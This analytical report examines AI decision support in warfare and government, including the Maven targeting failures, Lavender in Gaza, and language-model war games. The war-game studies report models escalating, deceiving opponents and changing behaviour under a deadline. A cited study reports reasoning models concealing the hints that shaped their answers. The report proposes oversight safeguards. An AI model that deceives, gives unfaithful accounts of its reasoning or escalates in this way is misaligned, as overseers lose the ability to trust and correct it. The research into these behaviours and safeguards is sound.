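On the third of these, Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an early analysis that found a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of his report in April and Centcom has held it since. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

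If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made an error of omission, much as Israel's leaders did with the listening devices in 1973. Some of the staff counted on Maven to warn them, but the system apparently wasn't checking the age of the data at the time.

A human in the loop didn't prevent this. David Petraeus, a former head of Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

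### Would better AI have saved the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The school had a website, was active on social media, and appeared in Iranian business listings. Software can search such sources for every site on a list and compare satellite images from different years, which no staff could do by hand for thousands of targets.

Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 sites on a target list have become civilian. An automated check finds 4 of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 995. Officers then need to examine 54 sites closely instead of 1,000, and they can remove four of the five civilian sites before anyone attacks. Even a mediocre check like this would be well worth having. But one of the 946 unflagged sites is still a school or a clinic, and the danger is that officers will assume all of them are safe to attack.

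The argument about what software could do is convincing, but it concerns a different use of AI from the one that mattered most in February. Commanders had acquired software to produce targets faster, and until the strike they seem to have invested much less in software that would remove targets from the list.

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information and tightened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

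Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an outdated entry may remain there for the next list even after an analyst overrules it. No public figures show how many bad targets the new checks catch or miss.

### Earlier uses in Somalia, Syria and Gaza

Finding out whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians on average requires comparing many strikes with and without AI, not examining one bombed school. The closest to such a comparison is Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It covers Somalia, where the US military began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017 at a base for special forces. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

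The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the analysis relies on timing, and other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. If strikes double and civilian deaths rise by half, the average strike kills fewer civilians even though the total is higher. And if commanders chose riskier targets under the new rules, deaths per strike could rise even if the software worked well. The analysis weakens the claim that Maven made war safer for civilians from the start, but it can't show that Maven caused the additional harm. The early software also did far less than the version used in Iran.

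Shabibi describes a case from Syria with a more direct link. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the soldiers watching the area had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had only pointed out the vehicle, but that was enough for a commander in the middle of a dangerous raid to order an attack.

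Airwars reports that in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria, the United States said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped choose the targets of particular strikes.

#### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. After the army checked a sample and found the system right about 90% of the time, officers could treat its output much like an order.

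One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was a man. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking that a target is male would catch only the women Lavender had marked and miss every man it had wrongly marked. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours. The length of the list also depended on the cutoff score officers set, so commanders who wanted more targets could get them by lowering it.

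The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' account and the army's could both be partly right if the rules required an independent check and the officers didn't carry one out. Outsiders can't settle this, because Abraham's sources are anonymous and the army has not published records of how long the reviews took.

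In Gaza, according to the officers, everyone knew that Lavender would be wrong about one person in ten, and the army accepted that. The failure in Minab was different, because the staff apparently thought that using the software would prevent mistakes.

### Nuclear warnings and the value of doubt

Automated early-warning systems have advised people on nuclear war for decades. On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

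His doubt also made statistical sense. Suppose the chance of an attack on any one night is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system would detect any real attack but gives a false alarm one night in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is still only about 9%, because false alarms are ten times as common as attacks. An AI adviser that reported only that the system is right on 99.99% of nights without an attack would be accurate but could badly mislead a president. A better adviser would report the 9%, though even the best one would have to guess how likely an attack was before the alarm.

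Petrov had other evidence and a few minutes to think. But a leader who is told that missiles will land in 20 minutes can learn almost nothing on her own in that time. Whoever interprets the warning for her therefore has most of the real authority.

### What language models do in war games

Researchers have mostly studied language models in nuclear crises by having them play the leaders. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional countries and had copies of one model run all of them for 14 turns. They tested five models this way. The possible actions ranged from waiting to a nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

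The political scientist Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, 329 turns in all. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

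In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none conceded or surrendered, even when losing. They also tried to deceive each other. Claude kept its word while the stakes were low, which built trust, and later did more than it had signalled.

GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when they had no fixed end, because it stayed cautious while its opponents escalated. When it knew from a few sentences in its instructions that the game would end on a certain turn, it won 75% of its games and became far more willing to use nuclear weapons. Someone who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it one of the safest models.

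These results come from 21 games with three models that their developers have since replaced. The models could win or lose territory but had nobody to protect, so they may have responded as they would in a board game. Payne's models also reasoned at length about credibility and bluff, in terms familiar from Cold War strategy. Their training data presumably included books on that subject, many of which treat a willingness to escalate as a strength.

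#### Some evidence for the defence

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter took the design of an earlier war-game study and added two changes that users could make without technical skill. These substantially reduced escalation throughout the game, and Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. But if some instructions can reduce escalation, others can presumably increase it, as Payne's deadline did, so the result is reassuring only about careful users.

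*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal but differed on particular actions, and aggressiveness varied with the model and how the researchers used it. When a model simulated a discussion among several players, the players hardly disagreed. Telling it that they were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the outcome. A president who asks one model to simulate a debate between her advisers may therefore get little disagreement.

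### Playing a leader and advising one

When a model plays a leader, each choice becomes an action that its opponent, often another model, reacts to, whereas a leader can reject the recommendation of a model that only advises. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of favouring nuclear use on any turn. If it plays the leader for 15 turns, the chance that it uses nuclear weapons at least once is 96%. If it advises a leader who accepts such a recommendation one time in ten, the chance falls to 26%. The calculation assumes that turns are independent, which they would not be in a real crisis, but it shows why a rate like Payne's 95% is weak evidence of what would happen with a person in charge.

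The person greatly reduces the risk in this example, but the remaining risk is still enormous. If she refused 99 times in 100, it would fall much further, to about 3%. So the result depends mostly on how often a leader follows this kind of advice, which the games between models don't measure.

In other ways, the games could understate an adviser's influence. They record the action that a model chooses, but an adviser also chooses which options to present and shapes how likely an enemy attack seems. A count of recommended strikes would miss a case in which a cautious president rejects every recommendation to use nuclear weapons but still orders a strike because the adviser told her that the enemy was about to launch.

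A model can also answer differently when asked for advice than when asked to play a role. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios and asked what a country should do. Some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1, recommended much more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also often recommended less forceful actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain in the same situation. An American official who used one of them might therefore get more aggressive advice than her Chinese counterpart, without either knowing it. These models are old, and newer ones may give different advice, but the test is easy to repeat.

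None of these studies has a person make the decision with an AI adviser. The aircraft experiments come closer because people made the final choice, but they could check the easier images against a guide, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A more useful experiment would put teams of officials through the same simulated nuclear crisis and randomly assign each team an adviser that leans towards escalation, one that leans towards restraint, or none. The researchers would have to record which options each team discussed, how likely it thought an attack was, and what it finally did. They should also run some of the games with a deadline.

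## Safeguards for AI advice and how well they work

Governments have tried for decades to protect leaders from bad advice, usually after human advisers failed them. Their record is a useful guide to safeguards for AI advice, because an AI writing a briefing can also leave out a caveat or trust an informant too much.

### What the United States changed after Iraq

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, largely in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the failure to find weapons in Iraq. The law created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies. It also required the director's office, ODNI, to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was objective, drew on all available sources and followed sound methods.

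ODNI first issued common standards for analysts in 2007. Several rules in the current version, *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), correspond to mistakes in the Iraq estimate.

| What went wrong on Iraq | What analysts must do now |
|---|---|
| Readers learned that Curveball was "credible", but not how little anyone had checked him | Describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, and whether anyone has validated it |
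| The 500 tons of chemical agents rested on a guess about tanker trucks | State the assumptions behind a judgement and what follows if they are wrong |
| CIA analysts dismissed the rocket explanation for the tubes | Assess plausible alternative explanations |
| Analysts grew surer each time they reused Curveball's claims | Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, and why |
| CIA briefers played down the Energy Department's dissent | Bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention |

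Analysts must also use a fixed scale of probability words, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. This prevents one agency from using "likely" to mean 60% while another uses it to mean 90%, but the ranges are wide. A president who would order a strike at 70% can't tell from "likely" whether the probability is that high.

In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) argues that the reforms improved analysis and restored leaders' confidence in it. He led the reforms until 2008, so he is judging his own work. He concedes that most of the required standards repackaged existing good practice, and that many of his team's most innovative ideas did not last long after he left. One idea that was built, the Library of National Intelligence, lets analysts discover that a report exists and who has access to it, even if they can't read it. The library might have helped analysts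 find the reports about Curveball, but not the doubts that officers shared only in conversation.

In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) are less positive about the directive. They think it made different agencies' papers easier to compare but otherwise improved analysis only slightly.

Neither account gives figures on whether papers that follow the standards are more accurate, and it is hard to agree on which papers follow them. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people with postgraduate training grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on the directive. Individual graders' scores were unreliable despite a training session, but averages across several graders were much more consistent. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three graders per report. An agency that applied the standards to AI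 briefings would need about as many graders per briefing, so it could probably grade only a sample.

#### A technique that didn't help

The 2004 law also called for "alternative analysis", and agencies trained their staff in structured techniques for it. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 to +2, then adds up only the negative ratings and picks the explanation with the least evidence against it.

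The aim is to stop her from collecting support for a favourite theory, but the method can favour an explanation that has almost no support. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and a fifth strongly contradicts it. Only the contradiction counts, so A scores −2. If one of the five pieces weakly supports explanation B, another weakly contradicts it and the rest are neutral, B scores −1 and wins.

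Researchers tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half had just learned the technique and used it, while the others worked however they liked. Both groups read about a man from an invented region with four tribes and estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe, given the tribes' sizes and 12 facts about him.

| | With the technique | Without it |
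|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error (random guesses: 33 points) | 26 points | 21 points |

These differences between the groups could be due to chance. Analysts who used the technique were much better at recognising which facts were informative, but that didn't make their estimates more accurate. A later review of six experiments found little or no overall benefit from the technique.

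Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging all 50 adjusted answers brought the reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. Software could make both corrections automatically.

#### The ombudsman

An analyst who thinks that superiors are distorting an assessment can complain confidentially to the ombudsman at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), who can start an inquiry. U.S. law also requires officials to survey intelligence staff about objectivity every year. But the ombudsman reports to one of ODNI's deputy directors and so, as Curlee and Feinberg point out, answers to the same leadership that would apply any political pressure.

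By July 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, had fired the head of the ODNI office that oversees the president's daily briefing and dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council.

Leaders can use quality standards to get rid of unwelcome analysis. The CIA retracted 19 finished papers on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, and its director said they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Lawfare reports that he gave no evidence for this. An office that audits a government's AI advisers would face the same danger if officials who wanted a particular answer could dismiss the auditors.

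### Israel's devil's advocate

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to challenge its own assessments. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Channel 12 reported that the head of the unit had warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The officer had written twice to all senior decision makers in the army and government.

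*The October 7 Attack* (Wyss, 2024) explains that there were many other warnings, although early accounts claimed there had been none. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had known since 2018 of a Hamas plan to invade but did not think it realistic. Junior analysts and border sentries also raised the alarm several times, according to the American research institute IDA. Lawfare describes an intelligence report of a Hamas plan to take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior officers say they flagged the report and their superiors ignored them.

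Many of the doubts about Iraq's weapons never reached top American officials, whereas Israel's leaders apparently did hear dissent, but it changed nothing. One possible reason is that leaders discount an adviser whose job is to disagree. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 2%, and such an adviser would warn of a real one 90% of the time. A warning then raises the probability of an attack to only about 4% if the adviser also warns in 45% of quiet months, but to about 27% if the adviser warns in just 5% of them.

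The unit's rate of false alarms isn't public, so outsiders can't say how seriously leaders should have taken its letters. One disaster doesn't prove the unit useless, because mistakes that it prevented would not have made the news. Users of an AI system that argues against every briefing would also struggle to know how seriously to take its objections, unless they kept a record of how often those objections proved right.

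### Safeguards for an AI adviser

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so. Several procedures could give officials who receive AI advice more ways to prevent harm.

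#### Writing down a judgement first

An analyst who records her own estimate before seeing the system's can compare the two. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's help. Some had to give their own answer first, wait for the system's suggestion, or ask to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an office that adopts one will probably get complaints.

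Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice doesn't eliminate deference. The medical experts who estimated percentages of tumour cells did this, and they still abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Researchers could discover this only because they had both sets of answers. An agency could keep the same kind of records to find out whether AI advice improves its analysts' judgements. The main drawback is the time it takes to make an estimate without help. The estimate is also independent only if it rests on material that the AI system did not select.

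#### Asking for reasons

Explanations often make people more trusting of AI advice, even though they seem like an obvious safeguard. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. People accepted the AI system's suggestions more often when it explained them, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

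Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI advice if they make the advice easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which people solved mazes with an AI system's help. If a briefing claims that a regime has become more aggressive, a long argument for the claim doesn't give a minister's staff anything to check, but they can check it if the briefing discloses that the claim comes from one informant and attaches the interview.

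A model's stated reasons may also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are old, but the result is a good reason to check the sources a briefing cites rather than rely on the model's account of how it weighed them.

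#### Planting errors

An office can test the people who review an AI's recommendations by mixing in some that it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

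In the office whose reviewers catch ten errors a month both before and after its workload doubles, the manager sees no change. If she plants 30 errors a month, the reviewers will catch about 15 of them before the workload doubles and seven or eight afterward. A single month's count is a rough guide, but the decline in the share they catch would be obvious within a few months.

Someone has to remove every planted error before it reaches a decision maker, and missing one could be dangerous if it is a false warning of an attack. Planting errors also measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and a subtle slant is harder to invent than a wrong date.

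#### Scoring past forecasts

If an adviser gives probabilities, an agency can compare them with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. An adviser who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers who checked strategic forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the forecasts were underconfident. Moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100% removed much of this bias.

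Scoring an adviser's predictions against what happened takes little effort, and it works well for questions that come up often and have clear answers, such as who will win an election. Wars are too rare to give an adviser much of a record, and a good score on elections doesn't rule out a hidden objective that concerns only war.

#### A second adviser

A second AI system is most useful when it works from different evidence, because models given the same files tend to make the same mistakes. This requires a second set of analysts or software, and resolving disagreements causes delay. Officials may otherwise pick the answer they prefer, so an agency should decide in advance how to handle disagreements, for example by presenting both sides' evidence to the minister at a meeting.

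#### Keeping a log

A useful log would contain the question, the system's hidden instructions, the files it searched, its answer and what the official did next. With those records, an auditor could run paired tests for slant on real requests. After the strike on the school in Minab, investigators could have used such a log to check whether Maven ranked the site or just copied it from an older list.

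Logs help mainly after something has gone wrong, and only if investigators can read them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) is about AI agents, but its proposals for audit rights, access to records after an incident and independent review apply equally well to AI advisers. Logs can also make users less candid. A minister who expects her questions to appear in a newspaper may stop asking the ones that reveal her doubts. The logs would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

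#### Giving people time

More time may not be enough, since the experts in the tumour-cell experiment deferred to the AI about as much without time pressure as with it. Reviewers probably also need separate evidence to check the recommendation against.

Checking advice also takes a lot of time. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. If 2% are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, she spends almost 17 hours for each error she finds. That is worthwhile to prevent the destruction of a school but not to correct a room number, so an office needs a way to decide which advice to check this carefully.

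### Choosing what to check by influence and stakes

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adapts a grid from engineering standards, with influence on one axis and consequence on the other. Influence is the weight that an AI system's output carries compared with other evidence. Consequence depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, how likely the harm is, and whether anyone would notice the error in time.

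| Influence of the AI system | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | Medium-high risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low-medium risk | Medium risk | Medium-high risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low-medium risk | Medium risk |

A government can't make a decision about war less serious, but it can reduce the AI system's influence on it by gathering other evidence, which moves the decision from high risk to medium on the grid.

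The weakness is in the safeguards Kandikatla and Radeljić propose for each level of risk. At low risk, the system runs by itself while people monitor it. At medium risk, a person approves each output. At high risk, people keep authority over the decision and the AI system works "strictly as a decision-support tool". A president who reads an AI briefing already has that arrangement, so the framework's strictest safeguard is the same situation in which AI advice is dangerous.

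In their more demanding example of a bank, a loan officer considers exceptional circumstances and can suspend the system if she finds systematic bias. A government could keep the grid and add similar requirements to its top row, such as a separate source of evidence and a human judgement written down before anyone sees the AI system's.

#### The IAPS recommendations

The memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on military decision support offers a more specific list. It makes four recommendations:

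1. **Accountability.** The Pentagon should name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting. Operators should carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, the system should keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers should review it as they would a weapon.
2. **Research and testing.** The government should pay for tests under realistic conditions, including time pressure and crises that could escalate, and for defences against tampering.
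3. **Purchasing standards.** The Pentagon should buy systems that resist manipulation and follow their operators' intent. It could also require faithful records of their reasoning.
4. **Training.** Operators, commanders and technical staff should learn how these systems fail.

Reviewing every target at every stage may be possible even at the pace of the war in Iran. If 1,000 targets a day need ten minutes at each of three stages, the reviews take 500 hours a day, which would require about 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. A large military could provide that many. Inadequate information is a bigger problem than staffing. People reviewed the Minab site several times and still missed the school, so the reviewers would also need recent images and records from outside the target database.

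Naming an accountable person gives that person a reason to object, but it can also make them what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others caused. The rule is fair only if the person has the time and authority to refuse. Companies can't yet guarantee faithful records of a model's reasoning, so a purchasing rule that required such records might exclude every supplier or favor the one that made the boldest promise. The memo's call for research partly addresses this problem.

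### A one-page summary for a minister

The hardest cases involve routine tools that occasionally affect a grave decision. For example, an official might use an AI system to condense a 60-page engineering report on a dam into one page, which a minister then reads before deciding whether to evacuate the valley below.

A mistake could have extremely serious consequences, but the system's influence depends on what else the minister learns. The summary may have little influence if the chief engineer also briefs her in person, but it has a great deal if she reads nothing else. The same summary from the same software can therefore fall into different rows of the grid, and the company that built the system and the official who used it may not know which row applies. The IAPS recommendations don't cover this case because they concern military systems.

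A rule requiring a full check of every AI summary would be too broad. A ministry that produces 200 summaries a day, each taking two hours to check, would need 50 people who did nothing else. But checking only the important summaries would miss some of the worst errors, because an omission can make a summary look unimportant. If the system leaves out a paragraph about a crack in a dam, readers will think the dam is sound and won't realise that there is a decision to make.

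A better rule would start by listing the kinds of government decision that need extra care, such as using force, evacuating a town or declaring an emergency. Before making one of these decisions, officials would trace every AI output that contributed to it and check each against the original documents. For everything else, they could check a random sample. If one summary in 100 leaves out something vital, staff who check five a day would find such a case about once every 20 working days. That is too slow to protect any particular town, but it would show officials that the tool has a problem.

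### What heavy restriction would cost

All these procedures slow decisions down. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause delays in medical emergencies, and it can also delay the response to a cracking dam. Burdensome rules can also lead people to bypass them. If the official system requires a two-hour check, a busy adviser may ask a chatbot on his own phone instead, and the ministry will have no check or log of the exchange.

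Restrictions on AI advice also block good advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had 991 people forecast real events. Those who could consult one of two AI assistants were about a quarter more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. One assistant was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened, but it also improved accuracy. The participants were members of the public, so experienced analysts might gain less.

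Human involvement can waste some of the benefit of AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A rule that made doctors rely on AI even less would not have improved those scores, although real patients don't arrive as tidy written cases.

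Intelligence agencies could benefit too. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can*, an opinion article, argues that AI tools might have improved the analysis of Iraq by keeping older reports in view and showing how analysts weighed each piece of evidence. It also warns that software answers the question it is given. In the article's account, the 2002 estimate addressed "what is the evidence that Iraq has WMD?" when it should have addressed how confident the agencies were. That warning was fair in 2023, but today's models can readily suggest a better question if someone asks them for one. The article's account of how the tools could have helped is plausible, but it includes no test of whether they would have worked.

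Relying on human judgement alone is also risky. The British analysts in the tribes experiment did only moderately better than random guessing, and people overlooked the Hamas plan without help from AI.

Whether a restriction on AI advice is worthwhile depends on the worst mistake it could prevent. Suppose a ministry makes 1,000 decisions, and people get 70% of them right alone and 80% with AI advice. Banning the advice would cause 100 extra mistakes. If there is a 1% chance that the adviser has a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster, the ban is worthwhile only if the disaster would be more than 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. A wrong decision to start a war could easily be that bad, but a wrong decision about an office lease or a parking permit never could.

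Restrictions can also be stricter for steps that a government can't reverse. The minister could order people out of the valley as soon as an AI system reports a crack, and let them return if the engineers find nothing. A false alarm would mean a night in a school gym. She should be much slower to cancel an evacuation on the basis of a summary that describes the dam as safe.
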